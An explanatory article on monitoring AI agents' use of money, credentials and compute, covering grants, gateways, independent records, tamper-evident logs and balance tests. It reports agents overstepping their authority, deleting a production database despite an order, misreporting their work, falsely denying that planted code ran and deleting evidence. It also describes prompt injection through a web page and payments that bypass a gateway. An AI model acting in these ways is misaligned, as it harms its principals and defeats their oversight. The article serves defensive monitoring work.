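# Runtime monitoring of money, credentials and compute used by AI agents

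## What AI agents can move, and when a movement is unauthorised

Runtime monitoring of AI agents' resources means checking, while the agents are running, whether money, credentials or computing capacity has moved without permission. An agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It can return text as a chatbot does, but it also chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending a payment, starting a server or logging in to an account.

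Firms differ in how much they leave to an agent. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents in commerce. At level 0, the agent advises and a person acts. At level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide on exceptions. At level 2, it transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, people set goals and constraints but do not review individual transactions. Monitoring matters most at levels 2 and 3, because a payment can go out before anyone has seen it.

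### Tools, credentials and delegation

An agent acts by making tool calls, each of which is a request to an outside function, such as a payment, a file read or a server start. The language model writes the function's name and arguments (such as a payee and an amount), ordinary software executes the request, and the model uses the text that comes back to choose its next step. An operator can route these calls through a gateway, a component outside the agent that logs calls and can refuse them. The gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so if the agent writes a script that contacts a payment service directly, the gateway has no record of the payment.

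Most services act only for callers who present a credential, such as a password, a card number, or an API key (a long string that a program sends with each request). The service can check the credential but not the intention behind its use. A bank's systems cannot tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that agents already operate inside US bank accounts in this way.

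Some payments now happen inside an ordinary web request. Under x402, a protocol started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an agent requests a resource and the server returns the code "402 Payment Required" with machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request. Mao and colleagues describe agents buying data feeds and computing time this way without a person authorising each purchase.

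An agent can also delegate part of its task, and part of its access, to another agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a chain that runs from a human user through a primary agent to sub-agents and tools, with trusted checkpoints that verify credentials along the way. Two of the paper's security goals are that each step can only narrow the authority it passes on, and that a thief cannot use a stolen credential outside the program that holds it. Designers have to build in both protections, because an ordinary API key copied to a second agent gives it the same access as the first. Administrators cannot always map the chain in advance, since agents can discover tools and other agents while they run. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) raises this difficulty against any method that assumes a fixed list of states.

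### One task, three accounts

In an invented example, a small online shop wants a program that sorts its product photographs. The owner gives a procurement agent $500, one cloud API key, 40 GPU-hours and two worker agents, A and B. (A GPU is a type of chip that trains and runs AI models; a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) Worker A finds and buys a licensed set of photographs to train the program on. Worker B uses the cloud key to start servers and train the program.

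On the first afternoon, A compares licences on several sellers' websites and pays one seller $180 by card. B starts a server with four GPUs and runs it for five hours, which uses 20 of the 40 GPU-hours. Before the training starts, B also sends the photographs to a paid model service, where a large language model labels each one, for $35 in total. To carry out one instruction from the owner, the agents have used a bank account, a cloud account and an account with a model provider. Each of the three companies keeps its own records, none of which shows the whole task.

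| Resource | What the owner granted | Whose records show its use |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 in total, for photographs and model-service fees | The bank and the model service |
| Credential | One cloud API key, for the shop's own project, for use by the procurement agent and its workers only | The cloud provider |
| Compute | 40 GPU-hours under that key | The cloud provider |
| Delegation | Workers A and B, and no other agents | The gateway |

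### When a movement is unauthorised

The owner in this example is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The word has this meaning in the law of agency, but computer scientists often use it more broadly. *AuthorityLens* (2026) defines a principal as any entity that receives authorisations and answers for their use, so an agent can be one too. The narrower sense is more useful for resources, because the question is always whether the principal behind the agents agreed to the movement.

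In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish authority, grants and approvals, which people confuse in everyday speech. Authority is the whole range of resources someone may access and effects they may produce. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Access to a tool does not imply any of the three. For example, Worker B's key may be technically able to start a hundred servers, but the owner has granted only 40 GPU-hours.

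An unauthorised movement is a transfer or use of money, credentials or compute that no valid grant from the principal covers. A grant covers a movement only if it allows the recipient and purpose, and the amount is within what remains after earlier movements. Suppose a grant lets an agent spend $500 in total, and the agent makes three purchases of $200. Each purchase would pass a check that compares single payments with the $500 limit, but the third brings the total to $600, which exceeds the grant.

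A grant is valid only if it is still in force when the effect occurs, which can be later than the request. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a worker that continues after its parent has changed the plan, and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome was unknown. In a retry, A might send the $180 payment, lose the connection before confirmation arrives, and send the payment again. If the first payment went through, no grant covers the second, even though it looks normal.

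A movement can be unauthorised without causing harm. An agent that overspends on something the shop turns out to need has still made an unauthorised purchase. Legal responsibility is also separate from whether a payment was authorised in this sense. National Law Review reports that Wells Fargo's new terms deem every transaction a customer's agent initiates to be authorised by the customer, so the customer bears the loss whether or not they asked for the payment. Heavy spending can also stay within an agent's permissions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) mentions an engineering organisation that exhausted its annual AI budget four months into the year. If nobody there had set a limit for a shorter period or a single agent, every charge up to that point may have been authorised.

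Some parts of a grant are much easier to check than others. A program can check whether a purchase exceeds $500, but deciding whether it counts as "photographs to train on" requires interpreting the phrase. A monitor that checks only amounts will approve a $180 purchase of something else.

### Attack, overreach and fault

Unauthorised movements have three broad causes, one of which is an outside attacker. The attacker may steal a credential and use it directly, or may use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. For example, a seller's web page might contain a hidden line telling any purchasing assistant to send payment to a different account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen,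 Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) observes that the attacker then commands the agent's tools without exploiting a flaw in any tool's code.

Agents also exceed their task when no attacker is present. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 test tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated services. For each task, they defined in advance the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing, and the actions that would fall outside the assignment. Agents were technically able to take those actions, but they also had a legitimate way to finish. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, produced 6,864 runs, and 19.2% of the runs contained an out-of-bounds action. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and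 high (19.1%). Agents overstepped even in runs that completed the task (1,209 of 6,327).

The headline figure seems too high for everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. They take it to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. Their judges may also have missed some oversteps, because they looked only for actions listed beforehand. The benchmark's 87 matched pairs of tasks are more informative. One version in each pair contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure, which can reach an agent through its settings, old notes or messages. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under injection, so a monitor that looks only for attackers would miss many unauthorised actions.

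The remaining cause is a plain fault, with neither an attacker nor a questionable choice by the agent. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) reconstructs a real incident in which a research step passed its work to an analysis step, which passed it to a verification step, which always sent it back to analysis, so the loop had no exit. Each step was sound on its own, and the framework's validator compiled the workflow without an error. The run cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, while a bounded run should have cost less than $50. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 and describes how a retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can end up costing thousands of dollars. Khan selected the incidents because they were overruns, so the catalogue shows that the fault recurs across independent projects but not how often it occurs.

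These causes can leave the same trace. In the shop example, the bank's record might show $360 in card payments when the owner's grant covers only $180. A hidden line on a web page may have led A to send the other $180 to a thief. A may also have bought a second set of photographs that nobody asked for, or repeated a payment after a dropped connection. In each case, the test is to subtract what the grant covers from what left the account and look at the remainder. This doesn't require knowing how an attack worked or why the agent acted as it did.

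The right response depends on the cause, since a stolen key needs replacing at once, whereas a loop needs a software fix. But investigators can look for the cause after the alert, and their first guess is often wrong. When a firewall flagged traffic from the servers training an agent called ROME, its developers initially suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. They later traced the traffic to the agent's own tool calls, as they recount in *Let It Flow* (2025).

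A monitor that ignores the cause of a movement responds only to what moves, so it can miss violations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent that was supposed to look up a sales target in its workspace searched outside it and read a private finance file. This was plainly out of bounds, but no money left an account, so a check on spending would not have detected it.

### Alert, hold or block

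A monitor can step in at different moments. Detection after the fact compares completed actions with the grants and raises an alert. It doesn't delay the agent, and it can use the bank's or cloud provider's own records. But the money has already gone, and Mao and colleagues count the irreversibility of transactions among the features that set financial agents apart from other software. Speed still matters a great deal, because an alert at the fiftieth dollar of the runaway loop would have saved nearly all of the $47,000.

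Blocking in advance means that the gateway refuses a call before it takes effect, whereas an instruction relies on the agent to comply. *Bounded Loops* cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze after acknowledging the order not to touch production. Nothing between the agent and the database enforced the order.

Holding for review is the option between the two, and the gateway keeps the action waiting until a person decides. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them unread. They also point to systems that execute a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so that a request sent on a Friday with a two-hour limit goes through before Monday's review. They recommend refusing requests that time out. They generated their list of threats with the help of an AI model and had an expert vet it,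 so it describes what could happen more than what has happened. A held action also needs a second check on release, because the grant may have changed in the meantime. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that is no longer valid because its approval was withdrawn.

The same test can often be used for alerting and for blocking, but a false alarm that would only take up someone's time after the fact stops a legitimate purchase when it happens at the gateway. Blocking therefore suits tests that are seldom wrong, such as a fixed ceiling on spending, and doubtful cases are better held for review.

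### Signatures, anomalies and invariants

Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from the older field of intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. Its example is an email attachment named "freepics.exe". A system that looks for that name finds it reliably but misses the same malware renamed "freepics2.exe". In the shop's case, a signature might be a payee account that other victims have reported, but it would miss payments to any new account the thief opened.

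An anomaly is a significant departure from normal behaviour. The detector builds a profile from a period of ordinary activity and compares new activity with it. If A usually pays known sellers during working hours, a payment to a stranger at three in the morning stands out. The method's main advantage is that it can detect threats no one has seen before. Its drawbacks, according to NIST, are frequent false alarms and inaccurate profiles. A large file transfer that happens once a month may trigger an alert because it never occurred during training. An attacker who increases activity slowly enough can cause the profile to include it as normal. False alarms are probably more common with agents, since two runs of the same task can take quite different routes.

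An invariant is a statement about the system that must always be true, whatever the agents do, such as "Total spending under this grant never exceeds $500". Checking this one requires only the limit and a trustworthy count of spending, not examples of attacks or a record of typical behaviour. This approach fits what the lecture slides *Detecting Attacks, Part 2* call specification-based detection, in which the defender writes down what the system may do instead of learning what it usually does.

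Experience with that approach on networks is a reason for some caution. Sekar, Gupta and colleagues report in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* that specifications produce few false alarms but catch fewer novel attacks than anomaly detection does, particularly when an attacker is probing a network or flooding it with traffic. Any attack that takes the total to $501 breaks the spending invariant, even if the attack is new. But an attack that redirects the $180 payment to a thief leaves the total well under $500, so the invariant still holds. Catching it requires another invariant that ties each payment to a purchase the owner authorised, and a record of the payee that the agent could not have altered.

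## The records a monitor can rely on

On the second day of the photograph project, worker A buys another set of photographs for $120. The agents have spent $215 of the owner's $500 so far, so the grant covers the purchase. A sends a payment call to the gateway, which forwards it to a payment processor (a company that handles card payments for sellers). The processor asks the shop's bank to approve the charge, the bank approves it, and the seller emails a receipt. This payment leaves five records. The delays below are specific to this example, since card systems and banks differ.

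| Record | Who writes it | When a monitor can read it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | The agent and the software that runs it | At once | Actions outside the logged tools; proof that money moved |
| Gateway log | The gateway | At once | Payments by any other route; the outcome, if the connection drops |
| Processor's record | The payment processor | After a few seconds | Which worker asked; what the owner had granted |
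| Bank statement | The shop's bank | Pending entry in minutes, final entry in two days | The goods; which worker paid |
| Merchant's receipt | The seller | After a minute, by email | Which worker paid; purchases from anyone else |

The gateway log is the earliest record that A does not write. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on shared servers in which the gateway logs every call, its decision on that call, and an identifier that links related calls. A useful entry also includes the arguments, because "A called the payment tool" could describe a $120 purchase or a $12,000 one. The entry records only the request, so if the connection drops after the gateway forwards the call, someone has to ask the processor or the bank whether the money moved.

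The bank statement comes closest to what the owner cares about, but it arrives last, and a pending entry can change before the bank finalises it. The receipt is the only outside record that lists the goods. It is much less useful if the seller is dishonest or if it is sent to a mailbox where A can edit or delete it. None of the five records shows what the owner authorised, which requires a separate record such as a signed mandate.

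### Why the agent's account is not evidence

The agent's trace contains the model's statements about its work and a log of tool calls. The harness, the software that runs the model and executes its requests, keeps this log.

An agent's own statements can be wrong about whether a payment happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and reported seeing a "Payment has been completed" dialog. The tool output contained no such dialog, and after another click the browser still showed the payment page. The agent then reported seeing the reservation details and created real calendar events from them.

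Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. The test was lenient, since reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file. The rate for payments may well be lower, because a payment tool usually returns a clear success or failure, but these results are reason enough not to rely on an agent's report to determine whether $120 left the account.

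Agents can also remove evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a planted file took the place of a software module and ran its own code when the agent loaded it. The code ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the security problem in their final reports in only 13 of them, and in some of those reports they falsely denied that the code had run. One model deleted the file that marked the execution in one trial and overwrote it in another. Independent file-system logs preserved the evidence both times.

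The harness's log is better evidence than the model's summary, and Smyth and colleagues used recorded tool calls as their standard of comparison. But the log still comes from the agent's side. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the code that misbehaves may also write the log, and that the company operating the agent could rewrite the log before the owner sees it. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them.

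*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, under a simple model, that reading such a log more carefully does not solve the problem. Applied to the shop, the proof compares two possible histories. In the first, A pays the seller $120 and logs the payment. In the second, A also pays a stranger $45 without logging it. The log is identical in both histories, so a check that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Every payment was authorised" would be true in the first history and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is that the log cannot settle whether every payment was authorised.

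### Comparing records with different writers

The bank statement distinguishes the two histories because it shows one charge in the first and two in the second. A copy of A's log would not help, nor would another program's summary of it, because both would omit the same payment. A check therefore needs two records with different writers, at least one of which the agent cannot change.

A monitor has to compare the agent's log with the bank's records in both directions. Looking up each logged payment at the bank, which auditors call a test of occurrence, exposes payments that the agent reported but never made, such as the imaginary completed booking. To find payments that the agent left out, the monitor also has to look up each bank charge in the log, which auditors call a test of completeness.

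Some experimental evidence supports the second writer. In *Hearsay*, people and language models read harness records and answered questions about what had happened. Some readers named the fault in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations researchers had made to a record. Zhao cites another result from the same project, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A log outside the harness flagged all 28, while cryptographic protection of the harness's own log flagged none.

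Disproving a claim of good behaviour takes much less evidence than confirming it. One bank charge that no grant covers refutes the claim that every payment was authorised, provided the list of grants is complete. Confirming the claim requires records that would have shown any violation, so the owner would need statements from every account the agents could use. If the list of grants for the relevant hour is lost, Zhao recommends reporting the case as undecidable, because the list may have included a grant that covered the charge.

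Whether two writers count as different depends on whom the owner suspects. The gateway log is independent of A, but if the owner hires an outside operator to run both the agent and the gateway, that operator controls both records. In Figuera's proposed protocol for this case, Sello, the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator holds the signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing in Figuera's tests. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The owner also cannot prove that the public log returned every receipt, and an action at a service that doesn't use Sello leaves no receipt.

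### Routes around the gateway

The shop can treat its gateway log as a full list of payments only if A has no other way to pay. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation, which means that every access to a protected resource passes through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

Designers can easily overlook a route. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, alternate credentials, direct calls through a provider's software library, programs launched from a command line, and background workers. *Governed MCP* (2026) places a gateway inside an operating system's core. Its author had claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 of the system's paths, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six that it did not cover.

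Suppose A uses a script to pay a stranger $45 directly through the processor. The gateway's running total stays at $335, but the agents have spent $380. The gateway would approve up to $165 of further purchases although only $120 of the grant is left, so the agents could exceed the $500 limit without an alarm at the gateway.

The processor's record and the bank statement still show the $45, but neither charge has a matching entry in the gateway log. That mismatch is the main sign that a payment bypassed the gateway, but it doesn't show how. A network log can narrow the search because it shows which machine contacted which address and when. The firewall alerts in the ROME case were of this kind. If A's machine connected to the processor at the time of the charge without a matching gateway call, a script on that machine is the likely source. If no machine in the shop did so, someone may be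 using the card number elsewhere. Payment traffic is normally encrypted, so network logs seldom show the amount, and an investigator also needs the provider's record.

All of this happens after the money has gone, so it is better to look for routes around the gateway before the agents start work. *ZeroGate* recommends trying to call the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gateway and checking that no other worker can still carry out the protected action. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to close a route. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's settings for tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one is a network whose only exit is the gateway, and the strongest is a credential broker, which keeps the real passwords and keys at the gateway. The resource itself can also block requests that bypass the gateway. In *Sovereign Execution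 Broker* (2026), the cloud's own interfaces reject any change made with credentials other than the broker's.

### Which agent did it

Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it, the task it belonged to and the principal behind it. A bank statement identifies the card used. If agents A and B each have their own card, a $120 charge on A's card points to A, but if they share one card with the owner, the charge could have come from any of the three.

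The shop already has this problem with compute, because all three agents share one cloud key. If an unexpected server appears under that key, the cloud provider's record may not show who started it. Replacing the key stops all three agents, including any that had nothing to do with the server. Giving each agent its own key would avoid both problems, but the shop would have more keys to issue and withdraw.

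Zhao works through a similar case, invented for teaching. An agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email went out, but the sender is unknown because the account is shared.

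*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires a system to tie each action to the human principal, the service account, the agent, the session and the permissions in force. Several agents may work on one instruction, so their actions also need a shared task identifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that assigns this identifier when a user starts a task and passes it to every later agent and tool call. The owner could then use the identifier to see that A's purchase and B's labelling fees came from the same instruction.

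A monitor can no longer link records by identifier once a service drops it. A payment processor may have a reference field for the identifier, but the bank statement may show only a date, a merchant and an amount. The monitor then has to match the two records on those details, and two $120 payments to the same seller on the same day would be hard to tell apart.

An identifier is also useless if the agent can choose it. An agent that fills in its own name on each request can fill in another agent's name instead, so the gateway should take the name from the credential the agent used to log in.

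### Tamper-evident logging in Airlock

An intruder who reaches the gateway's log could delete the entries that matter. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect such changes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The agent and its tools run in one virtual machine, and a supervisor runs in a second. The processor shields each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host computer. All of the agent's network and file traffic passes through the supervisor's machine, where a program called the agent ledger records it.

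The ledger records the policies in force, the decision on each file request, the connections the agent opens, and those that leave the device. It summarises repeated reads and writes of a file in one record. It protects the records in four steps.

1. **Hash chain.** A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. The ledger numbers each record and includes the hash of the one before. If record 41 shows a connection to the payment processor and someone edits it, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 42. Correcting record 42 breaks the link to record 43, and so on.

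2. **Windows.** The ledger groups records into windows, by default every two seconds, and computes a single hash that covers the whole group. One message can then protect many records.

3. **External anchoring.** Someone who controls the entire log could recompute every hash after record 41. The ledger therefore sends each window's hash to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones, and stores the signed receipt that comes back. The entry also contains the records themselves, up to 8 kilobytes. When nothing happens, the ledger still writes a record every ten seconds, so that silence indicates a fault.

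4. **Attestation.** The outside service can verify which key signed an entry, but not which software used the key. Attestation fills that gap with a statement from the processor's trusted firmware about the software that the machine started with. The ledger puts this statement at the head of the chain and ties it to the signing key and to the current start-up of the machine.

A new encrypted web connection opens only after the outside service has accepted a record of it. If A contacts the payment processor this way, the record exists before the payment request leaves. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection, and the ledger raised the mean time for a task from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups do not wait for their records to be accepted, so an intruder who takes over the supervisor's machine could erase the last few seconds of those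 records. Everything the ledger writes after such a takeover is untrustworthy. Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a development board that imitates the required hardware features, because no commercial processor had them yet. They argued that the system is secure based on its design and did not test it against attackers.

For the $120 payment, the anchored record shows when the agent's machine connected to the processor and under which policy, but not the amount or the payee. A payment to a thief through the same processor would produce the same kind of entry, and two payments over one open connection could produce a single entry.

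Other tamper-evident logs store weaker statements. PunkGo, presented in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), accepts an agent's report that it ran a program, together with hashes of the input and output. It checks the format of the report, but not whether the program ran or the hashes correspond to real files. In one test, Zhang altered the third of five stored events, and the tamper check detected the change. The same check would also have passed a false event if the agent had submitted it that way in the first place.

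## Detecting diversion by checking that the accounts balance

An owner can check for missing money by comparing the balance on a bank statement with the balance the account should have. Suppose the shop's owner opens a separate account for the agents' next project and puts $500 in it. In the first week, the owner authorises payments worth $200, and no money comes in. The account should hold $300, but the bank reports $285, so $15 is missing.

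A balance check is the same calculation in general form:

*unexplained difference = opening stock + inflows − authorised outflows − closing stock*

For the shop, that is $500 + $0 − $200 − $285 = $15.

The equation doesn't describe any particular attack, so the check needs no update when thieves find a new method, as long as the method takes money from this account. The check doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and some causes are innocent, such as a bank fee that nobody entered. A negative difference is also worth investigating. It means the account holds more than it should, perhaps because an authorised payment never went out.

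The figures have to come from different records. The bank supplies the opening and closing balances, and the owner's list supplies the authorised payments. If the monitor took the outflows from the bank statement instead, it would subtract $215 and find nothing wrong, because the transactions on a bank statement always account for the change in balance.

A payment that bypasses the gateway, such as the $45 from worker A's script, still appears as a difference. But the check has to include every account the agents can reach. If it leaves out a credit card they can charge, theft from that card won't appear as a difference.

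### What can be balanced

The equation works for money because a payment moves money without copying it. When A pays a seller $20, the shop has $20 less, so every dollar that leaves without permission creates a gap in the accounts. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) keep a separate balance for each resource, in fixed units such as cents. They forbid exchange between resources unless someone separately authorises it, because a surplus of another resource could otherwise conceal a shortage of dollars.

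A server with four GPUs that runs for five hours provides 20 GPU-hours of compute whether or not anyone uses them, so used hours plus idle hours must equal provisioned hours. If the job records account for 14 GPU-hours and the meters show 3 idle, the remaining 3 went to work that no job record explains. Nobody can save an idle hour for later, so the monitor has to balance each period separately.

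If worker B gives another program a copy of its cloud key, B still has the key, so the number of keys on record doesn't change. The owner can check that keys issued equal keys active plus keys revoked or expired, but the totals will match however many copies exist. A monitor can record only when a key was issued, when it was revoked and how often it was used. The number of uses can still reveal a copy. If the cloud provider recorded 52 requests under B's key and the gateway forwarded 50, two requests came by another route.

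### Four invariants

The balance is one of four invariants that apply to agents' resources. Zhu and Wang give formal versions of all four for agents that share a budget. In their ledger, every unit of a grant is in exactly one of six states:

*available + in transit + reserved + pending + spent + forfeited = issued*

Money in transit is moving from one agent's share to another's, and reserved money is set aside for a payment that has not gone out. Pending money belongs to a payment whose outcome is unknown. Forfeited money was reserved for a payment whose outcome nobody could establish, so the system has permanently given it up. Zhu and Wang call the pending state "quarantined" and the spent state "committed". A $500 grant might consist of $190 available, $50 in transit, $20 reserved, $40 pending and $200 spent.

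This ledger tracks rights to spend, which can differ from the money actually left. In Zhu and Wang's example, a receipt reports a charge of zero for an action that cost one unit, so the ledger still adds up to the amount issued even though the unit has been spent. Their proofs also assume that agents cannot bypass the gateway. After A's $45 script payment, the ledger would still add up, but the bank account would be $45 short.

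The coverage rule checks the ledger against real events. Every real effect must match exactly one authorisation, and no authorisation may cover two effects. In Zhu and Wang's notation, exactly one operation *o* covers each observed effect ι. The amount, payee and purpose must all match.

The budget bound requires that what the agents have spent, plus the most their pending payments could cost, stay within the grant. With $200 spent and up to $40 pending, the agents' exposure is $240 of the $500 grant.

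The remaining invariant is that delegation creates no new authority. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the budgets of subtasks to total no more than the parent task's budget. Zhu and Wang also require each worker's permissions to be no wider than those of the agent that delegated to it. Narrow permissions do not protect the budget on their own, because a permission can be copied. If $120 is left and workers A and B each hold a permission to buy photographs for up to $120, neither permission exceeds the owner's grant, but together the workers could spend $240.

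| Invariant | What must hold | A violation it exposes | A violation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Opening stock + inflows − authorised outflows = closing stock | $15 missing from the account | $180 sent to the wrong payee |
| Coverage rule | Each real effect matches exactly one authorisation | $180 sent to the wrong payee | A purchase the owner authorised by mistake |
| Budget bound | Spent + pending stays within the grant | A third $200 purchase under a $500 grant | A $15 theft with $285 left |
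| No gain of authority | Workers' shares and permissions stay within their parent's | Shares of $300 each for A and B under a $500 grant | A worker's misuse of its own share |

Checking the balance alone does not catch a payment to the wrong payee. Suppose the seller's $180 is redirected to a thief, as in the earlier case, and the agents make no other payment. The account opens with $500 and closes with $320, so the difference is $500 − $180 − $320 = $0. The agents are under budget, and no worker has exceeded its share. Only the coverage rule is broken, because the payment to the thief has no matching authorisation and the authorisation for the seller has no matching payment.

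Two errors can also cancel out. If a thief takes $15 in the same week that an authorised $15 payment fails, the account balances.

Double-entry bookkeeping has the same weakness. The bookkeeper enters each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. If the bookkeeper enters only one side, the totals no longer match. But they still match if the bookkeeper credits the right amount to the wrong supplier or leaves the transaction out of both accounts.

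The balance check is needed as well as the coverage rule, because the rule can't show whether the list of payments is complete. If the bank statement lists every payment, the rule flags the stray $15 as a payment without an authorisation. But if the software that downloads the statement drops that line, the rule has nothing to match, whereas the closing balance is still $15 too low. Checking the balance also takes less work, because it requires only totals.

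### When the meters are not exact

A bank counts to the cent, but many meters don't. Nuclear plants have dealt with this for decades, because they have to show that nobody has removed uranium or plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the same equation as the one above:

*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, and X and Y are the increases and decreases. If a plant handles countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake. If it processes material in bulk, a non-zero MUF is normal because the measurements are uncertain.

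Agents' card payments are countable items, but fees for a paid model service are more like bulk material. The gateway might estimate a day's cost from the text it forwards, while the provider bills by its own count, so the two figures can differ every day even if nothing is stolen.

The monitor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, explains in its *Safeguards Glossary* how its inspectors do this. They combine the errors of all the measurements into one standard deviation, σ, the typical size of the error in MUF (material unaccounted for). If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing, MUF falls within 2σ of zero 95.45% of the time and within 3σ 99.73% of the time.

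Suppose the gateway's estimate of the shop's daily fees has a standard deviation of $6. Some requests appear on the next day's bill, which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of $8. The combined standard deviation is √(6² + 8²) = $10. A three-sigma test for losses would raise an alarm on any day when the unexplained difference exceeds $30.

Suppose someone uses the shop's key to take $5 of model service every day. The daily difference averages $5 instead of zero, but it still varies by about $10, so it exceeds the $30 alarm threshold on only 0.6% of days. An alarm takes about 160 days on average, by which time the shop has lost about $800.

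Adding up the daily differences works much better. After *n* days, the leak has contributed $5 × *n* to the running total. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of *n*, to $10 × √*n*. The expected total reaches three standard deviations when 5*n* = 30√*n*, which gives *n* = 36, and by then the shop has lost $180. The chance that the actual total is above that threshold on day 36 is only about one half.

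By the same algebra, a thief who takes less each day gets more before the total reaches three sigma. With a daily leak of *d*, the expected loss at that point is 9σ²/*d*. Taking $2.50 a day instead of $5 raises the expected loss from $180 to $360, although it takes 144 days.

The IAEA calls this kind of theft "diversion into MUF". The thief does not falsify the records and relies on measurement error to hide the loss. Such theft is hardest to detect where measurements are poor or the plant handles very large amounts. A company that spends $1 million a month on model services and measures the cost to within 1% would have the same problem. Its σ is $10,000, so a monthly three-sigma test would probably miss a theft of $20,000.

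A thief can also hide the difference by adjusting the accounts. The glossary describes "MUF tuners", which are unverified entries for waste, discards or corrections. An agent that can post an "exchange-rate loss" or a "failed-job credit" can do the same, so these entries need outside evidence as much as payments do.

The 36-day figure holds only if each day's error is unrelated to the next day's. If the gateway underestimates fees by $5 every day, the running total grows as it would with a daily $5 theft. The IAEA calls this a systematic error, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Nuclear laboratories estimate it by measuring reference samples of known content. The shop could do something similar by sending test requests of known size and comparing the bill with the gateway's estimate.

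### Cumulative-sum tests

A plain running total becomes less useful as it ages. By day 200, the accumulated errors have a standard deviation of $141, so the three-sigma line is at $424. If a $5 leak starts that day, it has to be distinguished from 200 days of earlier errors.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by dropping old evidence that points to no loss. Each day, the monitor adds the new difference to a score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it has gone negative:

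*new score = max(0, old score + today's difference − allowance)*

Suppose the allowance is $2.50 and the differences on three days are $12, −$4 and $9. Starting from zero, the score goes to $9.50, then $3, then $9.50. If the next difference is −$15, the score returns to zero. Without a leak, the score falls by an average of $2.50 a day until it reaches zero. With a leak of $5 a day, it rises by an average of $2.50 a day. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, which is $80 in this example.

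The table compares this test with the one-day test. The CUSUM figures use a standard approximation, and both rows assume independent, normally distributed errors.

| Test | False alarms with no leak | Average time to detect a $5 daily leak | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day difference above $30 | One in about 740 days | About 160 days | About $800 |
| CUSUM with a limit of $80 | One in about 740 days | About 29 days | About $145 |

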